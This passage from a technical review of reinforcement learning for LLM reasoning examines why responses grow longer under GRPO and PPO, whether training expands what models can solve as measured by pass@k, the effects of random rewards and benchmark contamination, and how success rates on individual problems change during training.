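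Experiments that prevent models from writing words such as "wait" have given conflicting results. Kou and colleagues note that accuracy fell in one such study and hardly changed in another.

Changes of direction seem to accompany real uncertainty within the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its internal activity, and applied them throughout the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easier questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it, so the model had in effect settled on an answer before writing much of its deliberation. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions and the text moved toward the answer at similar rates, at least for R1.

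The researchers then had another model mark backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. These occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the predicted answer, which is evidence that such passages are not pure imitation. The finding is compatible with Kang and colleagues' results, because a model can recheck a settled answer many times without changing direction.

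But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tested whether the written change and the internal one happen at the same moment. Difficult questions could produce both without either causing the other. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's math data also point the other way, since shifts were less common in responses with high token entropy. However, token entropy is not the same as uncertainty about the answer, because a model can be sure of its answer but unsure how to phrase the next step.

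## Experiments on why responses grow longer

During training, a model may write longer responses because extra reasoning produces more correct answers, or because the loss formula, the length limit or the choice of problems leads to longer responses. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from the length curve alone, but they can separate them by changing one setting and training again.

### How the GRPO loss treats long wrong answers

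In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. In their paper on R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues show that this creates a length bias. If a response has advantage A and length |o|, each of its tokens enters the update with weight

A / |o|.

In the earlier group, 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. If these two answers share their first 99 tokens, and then the short one stops while the long one writes "Wait" and continues, the update discourages stopping ten times as strongly as it discourages "Wait". For correct answers, the update instead favors stopping, because each token has a weight of +0.0173 in the short answer and +0.00173 in the long one.

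These two effects oppose each other, and because the advantages in a group sum to zero, they would cancel on average if long and short answers were equally likely to be correct. But wrong answers tend to be longer, which by itself should train the model to write shorter answers. Dividing by length weakens this pressure, so long wrong answers persist.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. It objects that a longer response also adds more terms to the sum. The totals are indeed equal, since 100 tokens at −0.0058 and 1,000 tokens at −0.00058 both come to −0.58. But the model chooses one token at a time, so the weight per token still matters at each point where it could stop. The paper argues instead that responses grow because a negative advantage makes the final stop token less likely. The update does have this effect,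 but it also makes every other token in the response less likely, so the argument doesn't establish that responses grow longer overall.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), replaces |o| with a constant, such as the maximum response length, and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. It triples the advantage when 1 of 8 attempts succeeds, but doubles it when 4 of 8 do.

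When the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model was trained with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. Once the reward was rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the two had similar accuracy, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The length bias therefore explains the late growth better than the early growth. Dr. GRPO removes another term along with the division by length, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that division.

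The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length, but code can differ from a published formula, so the formula alone is not enough to tell whether this bias affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues checked five open PPO implementations, including those of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all five divided by response length although PPO's formula does not.

On MATH problems, R1-Zero's wrong and correct answers were longer than the base model's by about the same factor, whereas the bias should lengthen wrong answers more. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solves most of the problems that the base model failed, and its remaining errors come from harder problems.

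Smaller experiments do show the expected pattern. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school math problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. The test used only 100 problems, so the 14-token increase could be due to chance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and wrong responses led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

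Removing the division can also make responses longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. They argue that its clipping discards more wrong responses than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. In a model that handles images, responses shrank under GSPO and grew under GRPO with all other settings equal. Cancelling the division in GSPO had these effects on two text models:

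| Model | Average response, in tokens | AIME 2024, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 2,611 to 3,940 | 11.8 to 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 to 11,014 | 76.7 to 83.6 |

The same division can therefore lengthen or shorten responses, depending on whether wrong or correct answers dominate the update.

### Length limits and penalties

*PAEC* (2026) describes the 3,072-token limit in its runs as selection pressure against long responses, because truncated responses rarely earn a reward. Similar pressure may have limited the length of R1-Zero's responses until step 8,200.

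In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with length limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and tracked response length on problems that the model already solved reliably early in training. Their baseline was the shortest average length at which any checkpoint of the 4,096-token run still solved those problems reliably. After 240 steps, responses exceeded this baseline by 16 percent with the lower limit and 37 percent with the higher one. The run with the higher limit began to collapse soon afterward.

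Raising the limit at step 300 worked better. At step 400, the excess was 39 percent, compared with 43 percent in the run that kept the lower limit, and overall accuracy was slightly higher. The effect of a limit therefore depends on when developers introduce it.

Many recipes also subtract reward as a response approaches the length limit. In Liu, Yin and colleagues' text runs, the penalty starts 4,096 tokens before the limit and grows to 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Such penalties can discourage useful reasoning. When one was added to the simple *JustRL* recipe, accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off at 50 percent instead of 55.

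### Value estimates in PPO

PPO has another source of length bias, because it uses the value model's predictions to give each token its own advantage:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ_t is the change in predicted reward after token t. At the last token, it is the actual reward minus the prediction. Suppose the prediction stays constant and the actual reward is 0.5 lower. With λ = 0.95, the last token gets −0.5, the one before it −0.475, and a token 100 places earlier only about −0.003. These penalties add up to about −10 for any long response, which averages to −0.1 per token over 100 tokens and −0.01 over 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO with λ below 1 favors long responses after failure and short ones after success.

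To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. This correlation is weak evidence, because the formula gives longer failed responses a lower loss regardless of why they are long. The growth itself is more informative, because the model had no correct responses to learn from. When they used GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the advantage was zero in every group, so only the KL penalty remained in the loss, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

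The value model's initial predictions can also bias response length. If a new value model predicts 0.001 less reward with every additional token, then at λ = 0.95 each token far from the end gets an advantage of about −0.02, regardless of the outcome. This discourages longer responses, while an initial error in the other direction encourages them. The effect follows from the formula, but Fatemi and colleagues didn't vary the initial predictions. They recommend λ below 1 because they expect prediction errors to accumulate over long responses at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues, however, found λ = 1 more stable in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

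### Hard problems lengthen answers to easy ones

The difficulty of the training problems affects response length even when the algorithm stays the same. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their image model with GSPO on a general science set, its responses got shorter, but they grew once the team added harder math problems. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) attributes growth on hard training sets to the larger number of wrong rollouts, and predicts that the growth will last until the model solves most of the questions.

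Training on hard problems can also lengthen responses to problems the model has already mastered. Once every rollout for an easy problem is correct, its group has zero advantage, so the reward does nothing to keep the solution short. Updates from hard problems still change the weights used for both. Wan and colleagues tested this by training only on problems the base model solved in at most half of its attempts. By step 400, responses to mastered problems were 55 percent too long, compared with 43 percent after training on the full mix. Overall accuracy had risen by 11.8 points in both runs, so the additional length brought no measurable benefit.

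On these mastered problems, reflection words and repeated phrases became more common. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that words such as "wait" became more common as responses grew longer, on both easy and hard problems. A rising count of reflection words can therefore be a side effect of training on other problems.

The GRPO length bias may have contributed to the growth in Wan and colleagues' math runs, which divide by response length. But their web-search agent runs give every token equal weight, and responses to mastered questions still became 31 percent too long, so this kind of growth doesn't require dividing by length.

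They also tested whether the extra length was useful. Whenever all rollouts for a problem were correct, they trained the model to imitate a slightly older, averaged copy of itself. On problems that ordinary training had mastered by step 1,000, this shortened responses from 1,016 to 822 tokens. Accuracy was 99.7 percent instead of 98.6 on those problems, and 44.2 percent instead of 42.9 across all test problems.

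### When extra steps pay

Longer reasoning can also become more common because it produces correct answers more often. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with parity, the task of multiplying a list of +1s and −1s. They trained small models on a mixture of short examples, which give only the answer, and long examples, which show the running product. The models quickly learned the long method but could only guess when they answered immediately.

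Let p be the share of long responses. All of them are correct, compared with half of the short ones, so if training keeps only correct responses, the new share is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of a long response double in each round, so the share of long responses, p, rises from 1 percent to about 39 percent after six rounds. The change looks more abrupt if the model always picks its most likely next token, because it then answers briefly until p passes one third and at full length afterward. Under that way of generating text, with 50 inputs and p starting at 0.25, a few GRPO updates took response length from 1 to 50 and accuracy from chance to 100 percent. This jump came from amplifying a method the model already used a quarter of the time.

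The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school math problems, with worked reasoning in only 5 percent of the examples. GRPO then lengthened the model's responses and quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example.

Longer responses help only if the model has learned a long method that works. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning on parity too early, responses could grow longer without the model learning the task. In their hardest multiplication task, the model never learned the long method during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

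Experiments with length penalties provide evidence from more realistic models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), weakening the penalty on 1.5-billion-parameter models made responses longer and at first more accurate, but accuracy leveled off while length continued to grow. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a penalty that adjusts automatically to steer responses toward a target length. It cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 62.7 percent and raised its math accuracy by 0.8 points. Some of the long reasoning of a stronger 4-billion-parameter model was evidently useful, because the model lost 1.0 point when its responses became 26 percent shorter and 5.5 points when they became 38 percent shorter.

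### Runs in which responses get shorter

In several runs, responses grew shorter without any length penalty while accuracy rose. The *JustRL* model's responses fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 roughly doubled over the whole run. The team tested the model with a 32,000-token limit, so learning to fit the 16,000-token training limit is unlikely to explain the gain.

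That explanation fits another run much better. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on data that kept many fairly easy problems. Over 1,050 steps, responses became shorter, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 33 to about 70 percent under a limit of 16,000 tokens. But Li and colleagues measured 74.6 percent for the same model before any further training, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so much of the apparent gain came from finishing within the limit. Bounhar and colleagues claim only that the model keeps its original accuracy with responses about half as long.

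Fatemi and colleagues trained distilled DeepSeek models on small sets of contest problems that the models sometimes solved, and the models' responses became shorter as their accuracy on those problems rose. After PPO training on eight problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 shortened from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, though its accuracy fell from 84.2 to 81.0 percent. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent's responses also became shorter as its reward rose. The developers attribute this to fewer redundant searches.

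These models already wrote long responses before this training, whereas R1-Zero's responses were initially hundreds of tokens long. A model can gain by adding reasoning steps if it starts with too few, or by removing some if it starts with too many.

Shorter responses can also mean that the model has stopped reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced an audio model's responses to almost nothing. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), responses to a puzzle about number sequences shrank when only the answer earned a reward and stayed long when the format earned one too. The longer responses ended up about as accurate as the shorter ones.

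### Reading a length curve

Average response length alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Researchers can learn more by plotting length separately for correct, wrong and truncated responses, and by tracking it on a fixed set of problems the model has already mastered.

| Feature of the curve | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers keep growing after the reward levels off | Division by length | Divide by a constant instead |
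| Length jumps when the limit rises, and fewer responses hit it | Length limit | Continue a second run under the old limit |
| Length grows under PPO although no response succeeds | λ below 1 or errors in the value model | Change λ or the starting predictions |
| Responses to mastered problems grow | Training on harder problems | Change the mix of problems |
| Long responses beat short ones on the same problem before growth begins | Longer reasoning works | Limit length and see whether accuracy falls |
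| Length and truncation fall as accuracy rises | Learning to finish within the limit | Test every checkpoint with a larger limit |

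## Comparing what models can solve before and after training

When accuracy rises during training, the model may be solving problems it could not solve before, or it may be more reliably solving problems it previously solved only occasionally. Researchers try to separate these cases by sampling the base model and the trained model many times on the same problems and comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, and training raises that to 50 percent. Pass@1 rises by 49 percentage points, but pass@256 rises only from 92 to nearly 100 percent. If the base model could never solve the problem, its pass@256 would be zero.

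### Base models catch up with more samples

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions. On six sets of math problems, the base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and generated up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models led with one response per problem (k = 1), but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then led on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming problems and on math problems with images, although most of those runs started from instruction-tuned models.

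The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

| Step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

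On the test problems, pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that.

Pass@k can detect newly acquired abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k, unlike the RLVR models. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23.

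Lucky guesses could inflate these counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but guessing evidently doesn't account for most of the base model's rare successes. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

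### ProRL and the choice of k

Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL, a method for much longer training runs. They argued that base models match RLVR-trained models only in areas the base models already handled well, and that RLVR can greatly expand what a model can solve in other areas. ProRL adds a KL penalty to GRPO, resets the reference model periodically, and steers sampling away from zero-advantage groups.

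Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested the released 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL models with up to 16,384 samples per problem. Four members of the team had also worked on ProRL. The result depended on the task and on k:

- On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of the problems in one attempt and its starting model 12 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them.
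- On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tested.
- On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28 to 4 percent with one attempt but trailed by 30 to 40 percent with 1,024.

Over all 3,404 problems, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 new problems, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the claim that expansion happens where the starting model is weak. But the second model also failed on 113 problems outside mathematics that the starting model had solved. The starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the comparison is weak evidence about zero-RL.

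No value of k settles the dispute. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (the upper 95 percent bound). After 8,192 failures, the bound is about 0.04 percent. In principle, a language model gives every finite text some probability, so it would solve every problem with unlimited samples. The proofs that zero-probability answers remain unreachable therefore require a practical threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

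A larger k also makes lucky guesses more likely. With 8,192 attempts, random guessing would produce the correct answer to almost every AIME problem. At that k, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3 percent of AIME 2024 and the first ProRL model 83.3 percent. Training had concentrated ProRL's final answers on fewer values, so the trained model would hit fewer right answers by accident. Lucky guesses may therefore explain some of the starting model's lead. Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can affect the results at large k.

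### Problems entering and leaving the solvable set

The change in a benchmark's pass@k is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total, so it is zero when gains and losses are equal. In one comparison by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 logic problems before RLVR and 12 afterward, but only 10 of them were the same.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked which problems a model could solve during a run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). At several checkpoints, they sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The base model failed every attempt on 265 of these problems. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved only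 38 of them and failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, which left pass@256 11.7 points below the base model's.

| Comparison | Samples per problem | Problems | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 | Up to 1,024 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Wu, Xuan and colleagues, second ProRL model | 1,024 to 16,384 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| Wu, Xuan and colleagues, OLMo-2 1B on math | 256 | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |
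| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, epoch 20 | 256 | 976 | 38 | 152 |

Some of these movements are noise, because a problem with a very low success rate can yield no correct answer in one set of 256 and one in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. Of the 38 gains, 21 rested on a single correct answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if an unchanged model gives five correct answers across two sets, all five fall in the second set about 3 percent of the time. Among hundreds of problems, a few such cases are expected. Only 3 of the gains at epoch 20 had five or more correct answers, so the gains are weak evidence of new ability. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many problems appear to become solvable by chance.

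The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, but the base model answered 32 of the lost problems correctly at least five times, while the trained model did so for 3 of the gained problems.

To explain the losses, the researchers point out how quickly pass@k saturates. If p is the success rate on a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

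k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p, the probability that a single rollout succeeds, is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once one of 8 rollouts has succeeded, more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's responses less varied and so make rare successes on other problems less likely. The researchers call this overtraining. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in 8 rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from problems with no successes, because every rollout would have zero advantage, but this experiment used a reward of −1 for wrong answers, so the model learned from its failures alone. The researchers ran each method only once.

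By this argument, the falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' curves doesn't prove that the model gained nothing, because losses can outnumber real gains. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training expands it. The tracked runs show the reverse order. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, gains peaked early and losses accumulated. Wu, Xuan and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. On olympiad problems, its gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while its losses grew from 22 to 61. Both runs were short compared with ProRL, so a later expansion remains possible.

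### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly amplifies what a model already does, the reward may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under different rewards. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training.

| A response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
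| It matches the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer that the base model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues looked most closely at one explanation, a habit they call code reasoning. In 65 percent of its responses, the base model wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9 percent with code and 28.0 percent without. (A table in the paper gives the accuracy without code as 35.0 percent, but only 28.0 fits the overall score.) Under every reward except the random one, the share of responses with code reached about 90 percent within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, to 95.6 percent. With correct rewards it later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

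The researchers then induced the habit of reasoning in code by making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15.0 points, so most of the gain from random rewards was available without training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still did, so code reasoning is only part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards* also found that the model wrote less repetitive text after training. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4 percent improvement from changing only the prompt.

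Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 percent of its responses but was more accurate when it didn't. Training with correct rewards, or even wrong ones, made it use code less, and its accuracy rose.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits even though every kind of response is rewarded and punished equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to GRPO's clip. Once a token's probability has risen above an upper limit, the clip blocks further increases but allows decreases. Once it has fallen below a lower limit, the clip blocks further decreases but allows increases. Both limits therefore pull the probability back toward its starting value. But when a token is already likely, its upper limit is above 1 and can't be reached, so only the lower limit has an effect and the token becomes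 even more likely. Without the clip, runs with random rewards improved or worsened by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clip's bias is too small to teach the model anything useful, though it does make outputs less varied, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training an OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. The training prompts were strings of random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a math problem. Random rewards can therefore help models outside the Qwen family, depending on the checkpoint and the prompt.

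### The contamination dispute

Qwen's gains may also come from remembered test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark published after the model's release. They conclude that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data and that random rewards make the model recall stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for recall. It relies on the same clipping effect as *Spurious Rewards*, but holds that the likely tokens belong to memorized answers instead of a general habit.

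To avoid leaked problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the base model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems and none on the 10-step ones. These results support the contamination account but don't rule out other explanations, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty, and a habit that helps on one may not help on the other.

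Part of the gain comes from the prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' runs with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only restored the score that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets without the chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL results should at least beat what ordinary prompting gets from the base model. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still called the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

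Contamination also affects pass@k comparisons, because a memorized answer counts as a problem the base model can solve. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Yue and colleagues compared, completed 21.2 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems and 13.3 percent of the truncated AIME 2024 problems. But leaked problems can't explain the whole pattern, because the base Llama-3.1-8B also caught up with its trained version.

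### Amplification can be fast or slow

Most of the evidence suggests that training amplifies abilities the model already has. Given enough attempts, the starting model for the second ProRL model solved 98 percent of the 2,436 problems that the trained model solved. The other 48 may reflect new abilities, or the starting model may solve them too rarely for a success to appear in the sample. This ambiguity is one reason researchers also build tasks on which the base model fails.

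Comparing a model before and after training does not show whether the change was sudden. If the success rate on a problem rises from 0.1 to 90 percent within ten steps, the reward curve for that problem jumps. But a comparison at k = 4,096 would almost certainly count the problem as one the base model could already solve, just as it would if the rise had taken a thousand steps. Yue and colleagues' checkpoints are 150 steps apart, too far to tell a jump from a steady rise. In *Spurious Rewards*, code reasoning spread within 15 steps under most rewards and gradually under the random one. The final share of code reasoning was similar for the random and wrong rewards, so only the measurements taken during training show the difference in speed.

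## Learning curves of individual problems

A reward curve averages over many problems, so it can hide how the model learned each one. Researchers have to track the success rate on a problem across training steps to see whether it changed suddenly. In most runs, the model attempts a problem only 8 or 16 times each time it comes up in training, so the measured success rates are noisy.

### Waiting for the first success

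If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. GRPO also needs a failure in the group, so Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, give the chance of a useful group as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For hard problems, the term p^G is negligible.

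| Success rate | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts | Chance in 16 rollouts | Average number of groups of 16 until a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 63 |

Suppose a run has 17,000 training problems and samples 512 of them per step. It returns to each problem about every 33 steps, so the first success on a problem with a success rate of 0.001 would take about 2,100 steps. It would come sooner if training on other problems raised the success rate in the meantime.

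When a group of 16 rollouts contains one success, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the success gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. In a group with 8 successes, each success gets an advantage of only 1. If updates raise the success rate from 0.01 to 0.05, the chance that the next group contains at least one success rises from 15 to 56 percent. Progress on a problem can therefore make further progress faster, which the next section describes with a differential equation. But a lone success may be a lucky guess, and the same update includes hundreds of rollouts from other problems.

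### Adding up the curves

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the success rate on each problem climbs linearly from 0 to 100 percent within 20 steps, and only the starting times differ. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, for three sets of starting times.

| Step | All start at step 500 | One starts every 10 steps, from step 0 | Half start at step 200, half at step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
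| 250 | 0 | 24.5 | 50 |
| 500 | 0 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 510 | 50 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 520 | 100 | 51.5 | 50 |
| 750 | 100 | 74.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |

Each problem changes equally fast in all three cases, but the average jumps in the first, rises smoothly in the second and climbs in steps in the third. A smooth average, such as DeepSeek's accuracy by difficulty level, can therefore occur even if every problem is learned suddenly. A jump in the average shows that many problems changed at about the same time. They may require the same skill, but a longer response limit or a newly learned answer format could also cause the jump.

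In Huang and colleagues' theory, a gradual range of difficulty gives steady progress because progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones solvable. The researchers note that hard problems in practice may require rare skills that easy ones don't, a case their theory doesn't cover.

Real success rates rise less neatly than in the example. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K training problems through a GRPO run and estimated each problem's success rate at every checkpoint from 32 samples. The problems kept roughly the same order of difficulty, but their success rates moved up and down substantially.

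Some of that movement is noise. Li, Chen and Lu ignored changes smaller than 0.125 when counting reversals. But if the true success rate stays at 0.5, two estimates from 32 samples each differ by at least 0.125 about 38 percent of the time. They also tried a threshold of 0.25, and the two estimates differ by at least that much about 6 percent of the time.

### The "zero-to-one" jump

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, studied the moment when a model first solves a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten consecutive steps, with 8 rollouts per problem at each step. For each problem, they recorded the time to first positive, the first step with at least one correct rollout. They then resumed training more than once from the step with the most first successes, changing only the random sampling of rollouts.

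Failed rollouts may contain a sign that a success is near. One measure of this starts from the exponential of the token entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Its average over the first fifth of a response is divided by its average over the whole response. This ratio tended to be higher in failures on problems that the model soon solved than in failures on problems that stayed unsolved.

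In a similar test on programming problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the signal was weak. Given one problem that the model was about to solve and one that it wasn't, a related entropy ratio would rank them correctly about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ratio separated the two kinds of problems most clearly when measured over the first half of the response instead of the first fifth.

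The entropy ratio may identify problems that the model can already solve occasionally, rather than predict a jump. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will often fail 8 times and then succeed, but it would never succeed if its success rate were zero. To check this, researchers could sample hundreds of answers to each unsolved problem at the start of training and compare problems with the same success rate.

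### Flips in both directions

Problems also went from solved to unsolved. The table shows the number of flips in each direction on the training problems. For mathematics, the figures are averages over three runs. For programming, Zhu and colleagues give the number of unsolved problems at each step, which lets one work out the flips back to unsolved.

| Training problems | Unsolved to solved | Solved to unsolved |
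|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first continuation | 120 | 116 |
| Mathematics, second continuation | 117.7 | 102.7 |
| Programming, steps 1 to 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Programming, steps 2 to 3 | 20 | 27 |
| Programming, steps 3 to 4 | 18 | 19 |

Chance alone would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, as with the gains and losses in pass@256. If a problem has probability q of showing at least one success in a test, the probability of a flip between two tests of an unchanged model is q(1 − q) in each direction. The near-equal counts in the table are therefore weak evidence of learning.

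The flips may not all be noise, though. The probability of a flip in one direction is at most 25 percent, when q is one half. For chance alone to produce 116 flips back to unsolved between two tests, at least 464 of the 1,024 problems would need a q near one half. Fewer would be enough if the 116 flips were counted over several checkpoints, because each checkpoint gives a problem another chance to flip.

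Zhu and colleagues call the first continuation the good one because it had more new successes and they came slightly earlier. But it had only 2.3 more new successes, and a three-run average of 120 would vary by about 6 by chance. The second continuation had the larger net gain, 15 problems compared with 4 for the first.

Results on problems outside the training set are more favorable. On Math-Beyond, a set of problems meant to be too hard for base models to solve, an average of 12 problems went from unsolved to solved in the first continuation and 8.3 in the second, while 5.3 went from solved to unsolved in each, so some learning probably took place. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' run, some problems also became solved and others became unsolved over longer training.

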